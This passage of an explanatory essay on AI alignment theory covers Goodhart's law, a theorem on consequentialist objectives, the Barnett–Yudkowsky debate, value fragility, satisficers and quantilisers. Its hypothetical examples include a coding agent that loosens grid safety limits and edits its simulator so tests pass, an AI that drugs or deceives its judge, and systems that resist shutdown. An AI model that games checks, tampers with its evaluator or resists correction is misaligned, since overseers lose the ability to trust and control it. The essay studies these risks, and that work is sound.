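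Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and a system accepts only options that score above a bar that keeps rising. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and are independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail instead, and true value has a lighter one, the expected true value eventually falls back to what the system would get by choosing at random. This is because an extremely high score then nearly always comes from a large error rather than a high true value. Dantzig's diet program chose vinegar for much the same reason, since an error had given it a very high score.

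The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is rather strong for this result, since the makers end up no better off than if they had not optimised at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use clearer terms. In their weak Goodhart's law, optimising too hard is useless, and in their strong version it does harm. They proved that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which version applies.

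Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if scores have a heavy tail. A model could then reach any average score while hardly changing its behaviour, by very rarely giving an answer that the proxy wildly overrates. The theorem holds even if the errors depend on the true value. It shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it.

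Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers as people would. The scores mostly appeared to have light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Capping the scores would rule out this kind of failure. However, the reassuring theorems for light tails assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate.

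### Objectives about outcomes and objectives about actions

Most of this mathematics concerns loss in general. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) surveys several papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and notes that none of them is an attempt to identify which models would be informative about extinction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy come closer to the original worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective of a certain type leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe.

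The objectives in question are consequentialist, meaning that they score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. Deontological objectives instead score the actions themselves, as when a system is trained to copy what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because designers can use them to ask for things they do not know how to do. A designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing the cure. But this also leaves the system free to use methods that the designer would never have considered.

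In the model, the designer supplies an objective before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns everything relevant about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score. The result depends on how much the objective reflects the designer's real preferences.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two machines. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and leaves the world as it was. They call the best expected true value that such a machine can achieve the contemporary value. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what anyone wants, so it might rearrange the world to match some meaningless pattern. The best expected true value that this machine can achieve is the primordial value.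 Performance is catastrophic if its expected true value is below a safety threshold that lies between the two.

The definition assumes that life as it is now is much better than whatever a powerful machine with a random goal would produce. That seems reasonable, but the theorems do not establish it. The definition also covers much more than extinction. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The likely result is a serious blackout, which is terrible but falls short of premise 5 because a country can recover from it.

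### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem uses three quantities to give a minimum for how much an objective must reflect the designer's preferences. The threshold t is the expected value that counts as safe. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, which is roughly what a capable machine achieves with a random goal. The third quantity, p, is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a system which knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over all the environments the system might be in.

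If the system's expected value is at least t, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × D, where D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. It measures how much information the designer must reveal to raise the chance of a safe choice from b to t.

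The factor 1/p is there because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. If the possible outcomes fall into a billion groups and only one group will be attainable, the system will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer does not know which group that will be, so the objective needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome highest in every group. This takes about D bits per group, or about a billion times D bits in total.

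A designer could avoid all this by telling the system to do nothing, which takes very few bits and is safe in this model. But that is an instruction about actions, and an outcome-based objective would have to give a high score to whatever outcome doing nothing leads to, which the designer does not know in advance.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion. D is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a billion gives about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc. If people supplied the information only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would have to make at least 2.3 billion choices, since each one carries at most one bit. That is a lot of work, but people's writing also contains information about what they want, and the theorem does not restrict where the bits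 come from. An amount like this is not prohibitive. (It is only a minimum, and an objective could contain far more information and still be unsafe.)

Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure for their coding agent. Each outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. They think the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D reaches a terabyte only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The table below keeps the threshold at 0.5 and the attainability at one in a billion. It assigns every outcome a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so the baseline is the share of outcomes that are safe.

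| Share of outcomes that are safe | D | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | 1 terabyte | 1 billion terabytes |

Even if only one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, the minimum would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

### Are safe outcomes that rare?

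Marklund and colleagues interpret D as the information needed to identify a safe outcome, but their terabyte estimate is the information needed to describe one outcome in full. These amounts can be very different. If half of all outcomes were safe, identifying a safe one would take about one bit, however long its full record was. The estimate is right only if almost every detail of the record matters to whether the outcome is safe.

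Safe records may really be astronomically rare among all possible records, because most possible records are random noise, and a world that produced one of those would probably be unrecognisable. But a safe record usually stays safe if one timestamp changes or a customer asks for something slightly different, and the main theorem excludes this. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable doesn't help identify which are good.

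A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters. Every outcome in a cluster has the same value, so the system can generalise perfectly within a cluster, but different clusters are still independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

Clusters could make both parts of the formula much smaller. With a million clusters, at least one of them safe, 20 bits are enough to name a safe one. D would reach a terabyte only if the designer had to judge roughly 2 to the power of 16 trillion clusters separately. Marklund and colleagues note that D has the same form as before but do not ask whether it would still be as large.

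They consider attainability and argue that clusters make little difference, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, so a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

Suppose one cluster contains a billion different records of a year in which the grid runs normally, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance that at least one is attainable is also one in a billion, and with the same threshold and baseline as before, the designer still needs at least 2.3 billion bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, that chance rises to about 63%, and the minimum falls below 4 bits.

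The grid is probably closer to the second case. The exact record depends on the weather and on what customers do, neither of which the agent controls. But a competent agent could keep the lights on in most weather, so the cluster is easy to reach even though each record in it is very unlikely.

The assumption that clusters are independent is also hard to defend, because a designer who rules out killing people rules out an enormous number of clusters at once. But assuming perfect generalisation would be too optimistic, since a system may extend such a rule wrongly to cases nobody thought of, as in Yudkowsky's example of the molecular smiley faces. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Until someone does it, the numbers we put into the theorem's precise formula will be very uncertain.

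*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea less formally, describing a reward as a lossy compression of what people want, in which a valid proof and a fabricated one might get the same score. How much harm this does depends on what information is lost. People can still recognise everyone in a compressed photograph, for example, even though it omits most of the original data.

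### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies to a system that seeks a high score but is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies, the ones that leave the world roughly as it is. A single number sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty. They showed that some proxy and some level of optimisation will beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and it requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

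The proof uses a proxy that is a very faint copy of the true objective mixed with random noise. Under slight optimisation pressure, the noise is as likely to push the system towards something good as something bad, so its effects cancel on average. The faint copy always pushes towards the true objective. Gans's three answers follow a similar pattern, in which four draws do better than one and a hundred do much worse. Quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options, also rely on limiting how hard a system optimises.

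The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The improvement could be tiny, and the proof uses a conveniently chosen proxy, so a designer with a different one has no guarantee. Marklund and colleagues write that the right constraint on capability "yields valuable outcomes", which is more than they proved. The theorem also doesn't help a designer find the right level of optimisation. In Gans's example, the proxy's score rises all the way from one draw to a hundred, so someone who saw only that score couldn't tell where to stop.

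Marklund and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the problem, which is to let the system keep learning what people want while it works. Their main theorem applies only to fixed objectives. They also note that developers often train a system for a limited time and then freeze it before release, after which it is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective. It might still behave as if it were, and they would like to know under what conditions it is safe.

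### Which claim about "any objective" survives

Unlimited search would not ruin every imperfect objective. The proxy for A, B and C, for example, is imperfect but has exactly the right maximum. So the literal claim about any objective is also false.

The claim about unlimited search has solid support under certain conditions. When a system pushes a fixed objective to its limit, true value will collapse if the objective leaves out something that can fall very low and that competes for resources whose other uses bring diminishing returns. With heavy-tailed errors of the kind Kwa and colleagues describe, unlimited search will at least waste the effort. Such omissions and such errors are both common enough to take seriously.

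The claim closest to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued is that nearly any objective people could actually write or train would go wrong in a sufficiently capable system. Marklund and colleagues' theorem bears on this most directly, because it concerns how much information a safe objective requires. With a threshold of 0.5, that can be less than 4 bits or as much as a billion terabytes. The amount depends on how rare safe outcomes are and on how well a system can infer people's views of one outcome from their views of others. Both are inputs to the theorems, so the mathematics does not settle whether the claim is true.

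## Whether an objective learned from people would be good enough

The early examples involve objectives that somebody writes by hand, such as the number of smiles or the distance from a burning building. Developers now rely much more on learning. They train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust its behaviour using people's ratings of its answers. The model picks up judgements about what counts as help, harm or a stupid idea, including many that no programmer would think to write down.

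An objective learned this way will still differ somewhere from what people want, if only because people make mistakes and disagree with each other. Premise 1 therefore still holds, provided the objective stays fixed. But the worry would be much weaker if the differences were small and rarely affected the options that score best.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have made one part of the problem look easier than Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected. He agrees that MIRI never thought the problem was merely getting AI to understand human values, and that it always saw a further difficulty in getting AI to care about them. In his opening lines, he disowns a cruder argument that people often confuse with his, which is that MIRI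 thought AI would never understand human values and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 proved it wrong.

His subject is value identification, which means producing a function that measures how good any outcome is, accurately enough for a machine to optimise the function safely. A system can understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about what it knows or say nothing. Similarly, an art expert may know which paintings are forgeries, but that doesn't help a buyer if the expert won't identify them.

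Barnett found that GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He expected that before long one of its successors could serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning that it could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. People would have a function to give a powerful AI, but they would still have to get the AI to pursue it.

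Barnett's evidence that MIRI expected this part to be hard is fairly good. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI, and explained that Mickey's objective omitted other things Mickey cared about. As of 2017, Arbital said that critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for learning the true value function.

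Evidence also supports MIRI's view. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it. It gave the example of people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. In Edge's essay collection *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described the most important issue as constructing superintelligences that want good outcomes. Soares has since said that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal.

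MIRI therefore seems to have expected both parts to be hard, as Barnett says, but never to have thought that solving the first would be enough. Timing probably explains much of the surprise. In 2010 someone said that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If machines learned to understand language shortly before they became uncontrollable, nobody would have time to use that understanding to specify a goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good at language so early, and called it an update to some of their models.

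Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows only that machines must learn them, because nobody could write them out by hand. That seems right, but a system's good answers to ethical questions are weaker evidence of how it will act than of what it has learned, and current agents sometimes cheat on the tests people set them.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky wrote in his May 2024 note on the Outcome Pump story that the complexity of human values matters because people need to get a superintelligence to care about those values, regardless of what it can predict. Barnett answered in the comments that a good value function would make this easier. Engineers would only have to get an AI to care about that function, rather than about something as complex as human values, and they could connect the function to the AI directly.

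Yudkowsky thought the problem would be too hard even with a perfect evaluator, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. He also argued that engineers can't connect a function to an AI directly, since the function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If that thing is a person who presses a button when they approve, an AI that experiments to find out what really controls the button will discover that it can control it by drugging the person or by building a robot to seize the button.

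Replacing the person with a language model does not remove this weakness, because a capable enough system might interfere with the computer the model runs on, the inputs it reads or the scores it stores. A judge with perfect values would have the same weakness, because the system would be changing the judge rather than finding an outcome the judge gets wrong.

How serious this is depends partly on when the judge evaluates a plan. Suppose a system proposes plans, and the judge scores each one before anybody carries it out. A plan to drug the judge scores badly, because the judge has not yet been drugged and objects to it. The same plan scores very well if the system instead tries to get as many button presses as it can in the future. Designers would prefer the first arrangement, but it relies on the judge knowing what the plan involves, and a planner that also writes the description can leave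 out the drug.

Barnett was more optimistic that overseers would stay in control. He pointed out that judging a piece of work tends to be easier than producing it, and that people can use tools with no goals of their own to check and monitor an AI. This is convincing for work like a sudoku, because anyone can check a finished one in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. It is less convincing for a ten-year economic plan, because finding out whether the plan worked might take about ten years.

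Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Barnett complained that when he made a claim about specifying values, Yudkowsky kept responding with a claim about getting AI to care about them. Yudkowsky complained that Barnett was using a story with one narrow point to attack a much larger argument. Another commenter suggested that machines can now compute very complex functions, including rough versions of human values, and that any remaining difficulty is in making such a function the AI's values.

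The complexity of a learned function would hardly matter if developers could install it whole, but it might matter a great deal if they have only partial control over an AI's goals. For example, suppose training can fix 1,000 bits of an AI's goal and leaves the rest to chance. Developers could then give the AI a goal that takes 900 bits to specify but not one that takes 2,000, even if the AI understood both perfectly.

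### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky's position relies on the distinction Bostrom drew in his 2014 book between knowing what people meant and being motivated by it. In Bostrom's example, a machine asked to make people happy may well know that nobody wanted an endless loop of drugged bliss, but it would care what they meant only if that helped it achieve its own goal. Similarly, tax advisers often know exactly what a law was for, and that knowledge helps them find a way round it.

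Years later, a writer on LessWrong called this passage a mistake, arguing that AIs will probably understand what we mean before they are superintelligent. Readers objected that Bostrom's machine does understand, so the passage is evidence for the opposite. The writer replied that in Bostrom's book, programmers have to specify the goal before the machine understands anything. He pointed out that programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and locations in memory. By the time the machine had worked out what happiness is, it would be too powerful for anyone to change its goal.

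Language models reverse this order. They learn a fairly good concept of happiness from text before developers train most of their behaviour, and developers can still correct them during that training. Other readers replied that this may not help, because developers can't reliably extract a concept from one model and make it another model's goal. They noted that Bostrom called his problem "value loading", not "value understanding".

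The critic chose a poor quotation but had a reasonable point about the chapter on programming happiness. The point is less fair as a summary of Bostrom's views, because he had suggested in 2003 that designers could ask the machine to estimate what they would have wanted, which uses understanding that the machine acquires later. The critic still thought that just training a system to please a language model would "definitely get bad results", but that a problem that had once looked impossible even in principle was now "merely tricky".

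### Is human value fragile?

Developers might get a system to pursue a learned objective that is close to what people want but not exactly right. In an essay that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argued that any future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals would "contain almost nothing of worth". He thought human value had several parts, and that losing some of them could make the rest worthless.

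Yudkowsky's examples included boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. Without contact with reality, people might spend their lives inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A civilisation that lacked consciousness could go on producing what looked like art, friendship and science with nobody there to experience any of it. He sometimes made the more general claim that if somebody began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly.

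Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected that his examples are very particular kinds of small change, in which the description leaves out something important, like a description of a face that leaves out the nostrils. A person writing a list might well do that. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces also has an imperfect idea of them, but its errors are milder, and most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. Grace suspected that learned values would be wrong in this milder way too, and that people might see the resulting future as a wondrous utopia, if not the best one possible.

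Some of her readers replied that nobody knows how to measure how close two goals are. Goals that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and the AI may treat outcomes that people would never confuse as equivalent. One reader proposed finding the image that an image classifier scores as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. When researchers search for images that activate a network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns unless they restrict the search.

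The noise does not refute Grace's point about faces. A system that generates faces is built to produce something typical of the faces it has seen, while a search for the most catlike image looks for an extreme. The same network might do well at the first task and badly at the second. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that imitate people's ordinary behaviour and weakest for a maximiser.

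### Does a slightly wrong goal end in something worthless?

The best argument Carlsmith found for expecting value to be fragile in general is a version of extremal Goodhart, in which a slightly wrong objective stops matching the true one once the search goes far beyond ordinary options. If the match breaks down completely, an option's having the highest possible score gives no information about its true value. People should then expect it to be about as good as an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anybody.

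Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can break down when the score contains very large errors, but under other conditions the best-scoring options stay good. A slightly wrong goal can also remain partly right when fully maximised. If someone values music and friendship equally, a machine that maximises the sum of the two but gives music a little too much weight may produce slightly too much music.

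The fragility argument also has awkward consequences for people, because their values differ too and the argument sets no limit on how small a difference can matter. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat one perfect experience endlessly, or to live in a machine that supplies illusions. On Yudkowsky's account, a future designed by these friends might have lost everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions. But if they took their goals to extremes, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one.

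Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines. Several lines stop at the same stations between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger going that far can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, the lines separate and finish at opposite ends of the map.

Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you couldn't safely trust anyone else with the future, and perhaps not even yourself next week, if something you read had changed your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, something prevents small differences in values from ruining everything, at least among humans, and it might also apply to some AIs. Yudkowsky could reply that humans have more in common with each other than with any AI, or that they would come to agree if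 they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers the second reply a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. No human has ever had the power to rearrange galaxies, so history doesn't settle whether Carlsmith is right.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, also asked how much optimisation it takes for these differences to matter. He worried that the paperclip example makes value look more fragile than it is, because even a mild preference for paperclips leaves out nearly everything people want. By contrast, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, might behave almost exactly as people hoped when choosing among ordinary options. Carlsmith thinks some degree of extremity is needed before its choices diverge from what people want, and regards how much as an open question.

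An AI's options therefore matter as well as its values. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes an approach to building powerful AI safely that involves controlling both. If an AI with slightly odd values can only draft letters for a person to approve, it has far fewer ways to find the extreme cases than if it could act anywhere.

### Ordinary cases and selected cases

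Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand a judge better than an ordinary person. He points out that Yudkowsky's own story was about capturing the judgements that "you would make", not those of an ideal being. Yudkowsky has also said that he is not asking for perfection, and would count it as success if an AI simply didn't kill everyone. That standard is much lower than getting human values exactly right, but it applies to whatever a powerful system chooses to do, and the judge's record on everyday questions may be a poor guide to how well it would judge those choices.

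People have the same problem. Investors who are good at judging ordinary businesses still lose their savings to fraudsters, because a fraudster designs a business to impress investors. Their judgement has not become worse, but they are facing a case that someone selected to fool them.

Suppose two judges each misjudge one plan in 10,000. The first errs only by scoring good plans too low, while the second errs only by giving disastrous plans the highest possible score. Testing a judge on 1,000 ordinary plans has only about a 10% chance of revealing a mistake, so both will probably appear faultless. If a system then searches 100,000 plans and carries out the one with the best score, it may miss a few good ideas with the first judge, but with the second it is almost certain to find a disastrous plan and choose it.

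Testing more ordinary plans would help, but it is an inefficient way to find rare mistakes. A better test is to have an optimiser search for plans that the judge scores highly, and then have people investigate what those plans really do. The investigators would need to work without relying on the optimiser's descriptions, since a misleading description may be why a plan scored so well. They could then repeat the test with more and more search. If the plans actually improve as their scores rise, the judge is still reliable, but if they get worse, the optimiser has begun to exploit it.

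Barnett's evidence from GPT-4 came almost entirely from people asking it ordinary questions and getting sensible answers. They were not searching through thousands of outcomes for the one it would overrate most. Passing a test that included such a search would be much better evidence, but only about systems that search no harder than the optimiser in the test. A more capable optimiser might find a plan that the test's optimiser could not, or a way to interfere with the judge itself.

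## Whether limited goals or limited effort avoid the problem

The paperclip machine is designed to make as many paperclips as possible, so a natural reply is to limit its goal, which changes which outcomes score well. If its makers need a million paperclips, they could make that the whole goal and expect the machine to stop when it has them. Or they could limit its search, changing how it chooses among the options it finds, so that it accepts a good enough plan instead of looking for the best one.

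### A million paperclips

Bostrom expected a limited goal to fail. In a passage from his 2014 book that John Danaher quotes for IEET, he argues that a sensible machine "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, since its sensors might be faulty or it might have miscounted. Making a few more paperclips reduces the chance that it has fallen short, and nothing else affects its score, so it keeps making them. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to examine the obscure ways it could be mistaken.

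Nick Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for turning vast resources into equipment for a goal that seems to need very little. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to have ten paperclips. Becoming more certain that it has ten always serves that goal better than doing nothing. Asking for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, removes the reason to overproduce, but the machine can still keep recounting to become more certain.

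People stop checking that they have achieved a goal because they want other things too. Someone leaving for a holiday may go back once to check that the front door is locked, but they won't spend the fortnight guarding it, because they would miss the holiday. A machine with a single goal has no competing reason to stop checking.

### The cauldron

Yudkowsky makes the same argument with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk, a robot's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This looks harmless because the robot can never score more than 1 and the goal concerns only one cauldron.

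If a robot's utility is 1 when a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Suppose that pouring in four buckets and shutting down gives a probability of 0.999. The robot could instead build copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes some water. If that raises the probability to 0.9999, a maximiser will build the copies, as Yudkowsky points out. It will do so even if the refilling floods the workshop, because the objective has no term for the workshop's state. The next improvement might be only from 0.9999 to 0.99999, but although utility is capped at 1, the probability never reaches 1, so more effort can always help a little.

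Penalising the robot for effort might fix this, but only if the designers can measure effort. If the penalty is 0.001 for every bucket after the fourth, even one extra bucket loses more than the 0.0009 that the copies would gain. Yudkowsky imagines measuring effort by weight and telling the robot to move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The robot uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, which flood the workshop. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover everything that happens because of the robot, including what other machines do.

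### Deadlines

A limit on time may work better. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow uses the case in a wider argument about which instrumental goals an agent with unknown desires would pursue.

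The milk example shows that a goal can make grand preparations irrational, but the goal doesn't limit what the agent does after the delivery. Once the milk is on the doorstep, the agent can begin to doubt that it delivered the milk. It loses nothing by turning the earth into computers to check, because if it finds a mistake, it can still make the delivery.

The goal "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" seems to prevent endless checking, because once the time is up the agent has either succeeded or failed, and checking cannot change which. The same is true of making a million paperclips today. On this view, a goal has to be limited in both amount and time to avoid the problem.

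Bostrom's reasoning still applies to the deadline. If the agent can't be certain that it delivered the milk, it can't be certain that the ten minutes are over either, because its clock may be fast. Acting after its clock shows ten minutes can help only in the very unlikely case that there is still time left, but a strict maximiser with nothing else to gain will act on that chance. A small penalty for effort would stop it if the designers could measure effort properly.

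A deadline also doesn't limit what happens before it. Ten minutes is too short for today's machines to rebuild much of the world, but a more capable system could do more in that time. And many of the jobs people would most like to give a powerful system, such as curing a disease, take years.

### When extreme measures could backfire

The cauldron calculation assumes that extreme measures can only help. But a robot that fills a workshop with copies of itself may alarm the people who work there, who may then unplug it and empty the cauldron.

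Suppose the copies give a 0.9999 chance of success if nobody interferes but only 0.5 if somebody does. If the chance of interference is 1%, the plan's overall chance of success is 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.995. The four buckets give 0.999, so the robot, which still maximises its chance of success, pours them and shuts down.

This is a good reply to the simplest version of Bostrom's argument. Each new check removes less doubt than the last, while the risk of provoking people may stay the same or grow. After a thousand recounts, almost any risk will be larger than the chance that the count is still wrong. Gallow makes a similar point about people. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail.

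The protection this gives depends on how capable the system is. In the example, the copies become the better plan once the chance of interference falls below about 1 in 550. A robot that could hide or defend the copies might reduce the chance that far. Gallow warns against assuming that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, since what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. But the cauldron robot's goal is known, and the only drawback for it is a lower chance of a full cauldron.

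The risk of interference also deters a system only while interference could still stop it from achieving its goal. If its goal is to have made a million paperclips at some time, and it made them yesterday, nobody can undo that by unplugging it today. A repeating goal, such as making ten million paperclips every year, avoids this problem because provoking people this year could ruin next year's production. But such a goal also gives the system a lasting reason to prevent people from ever shutting it down. A goal of making a few trillion paperclips could bring the system into conflict with humanity for the same reason, even though the number is limited.

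### Good enough

The cauldron robot is still a maximiser, because it picks the plan with the highest probability of success. A satisficer instead accepts any plan that is good enough. It aims for a set level, and its behaviour changes when it reaches that level. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea to describe how people make decisions, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that he did not mean a way of approximating the best choice with less effort.

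Suppose a satisficing robot accepts any plan with at least a 0.999 chance of filling the cauldron. Pouring in four buckets of water meets that threshold, and the robot has no reason to prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance. But flooding the room also meets it, so the robot could do that instead. Which plan it chooses depends on how it searches. If it checks ordinary plans first and takes the first one that passes, it may never evaluate flooding the room.

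Yudkowsky doubts that designers could rely on a satisficer to avoid extreme plans, because any of the many processes inside the system might be maximising something. In his example, one of the algorithms that suggest plans minimises disk space. If "fill the room with water" takes less space to write down than "add four buckets and shut down safely", the algorithm suggests flooding the room, and the satisficer accepts that plan because it is good enough. The system therefore does something extreme even though the part that makes the final choice isn't looking for an extreme plan.

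He also points out that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Handing the job to something that will get the best result is often an easy way to get a good enough result, and the satisficer's rule allows this. By contrast, a maximiser usually has a reason to build successors that maximise the same thing.

The level a satisficer aims for also matters, because if only extreme plans reach it, the satisficer will need one of them as much as a maximiser does. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a simple learning rule for choosing repeatedly among a few actions, and finds that the learner never settles down when its level is too high. According to IEET, Bostrom thought that a machine with a level of 95% might not choose a way of reaching it that would seem natural to a human. His concern shows that a satisficer can go wrong, but gives no reason to think that it usually will.

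*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a more careful version, in which the designer sets an acceptable range for one or more quantities and the agent looks for plans whose expected totals fall within it. The agent then chooses among those plans using separate criteria for safety and performance. This second step is necessary because a plan with an acceptable average can still be a gamble. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of pouring 4,000 buckets, and otherwise pouring none, delivers four buckets on average. A safety criterion could rule this plan out, but if the agent picks the plan with the best safety score, that score becomes another proxy for it to maximise.

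### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the quantiliser, a system that limits its search and comes with a guarantee. It starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a person might choose, each weighted by how likely the person is to choose it. It ranks the plans by expected score and keeps only the best ones, up to 1% of the total weight. It then picks one of these at random, still favouring the plans a person is more likely to choose.

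Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous. At worst, the objective wrongly ranks every disastrous plan in the top 1%. Disasters are then a hundred times as common in that group as among ordinary plans, or one in 10,000.

If the quantiliser keeps a fraction q of the ordinary plans, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. The average harm therefore can't rise by more than the same factor, however badly the designers wrote the objective, as long as no plan's hidden harm is negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives two examples, that choosing from the top 10% of plans does at most ten times as much harm on average as relying on ordinary plans, and that choosing from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much.

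Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on risk. *When to use quantilization* explains why. Suppose the designers let no plan become more than a hundred times as likely as it was before. They get the highest expected score by raising the best plan to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top 1%, so the result is a quantiliser.

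Random choice works here because errors in the reward turn up in the situations an optimiser prefers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that reads its reward in each situation it could be in, when a few of the readings are wrong. A maximiser heads for the highest reading, which may well be wrong. An agent that picks at random from all the situations with high readings will do nearly as well as possible if few of those readings are wrong. If the errors were scattered at random, choosing at random would achieve nothing.

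The limit reduces performance because it applies to good plans as well as bad ones. The table below assumes that one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and one in a billion is brilliant.

| Plans kept | Highest possible chance of disaster | Highest possible chance of the brilliant plan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
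| Top 0.0001% | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

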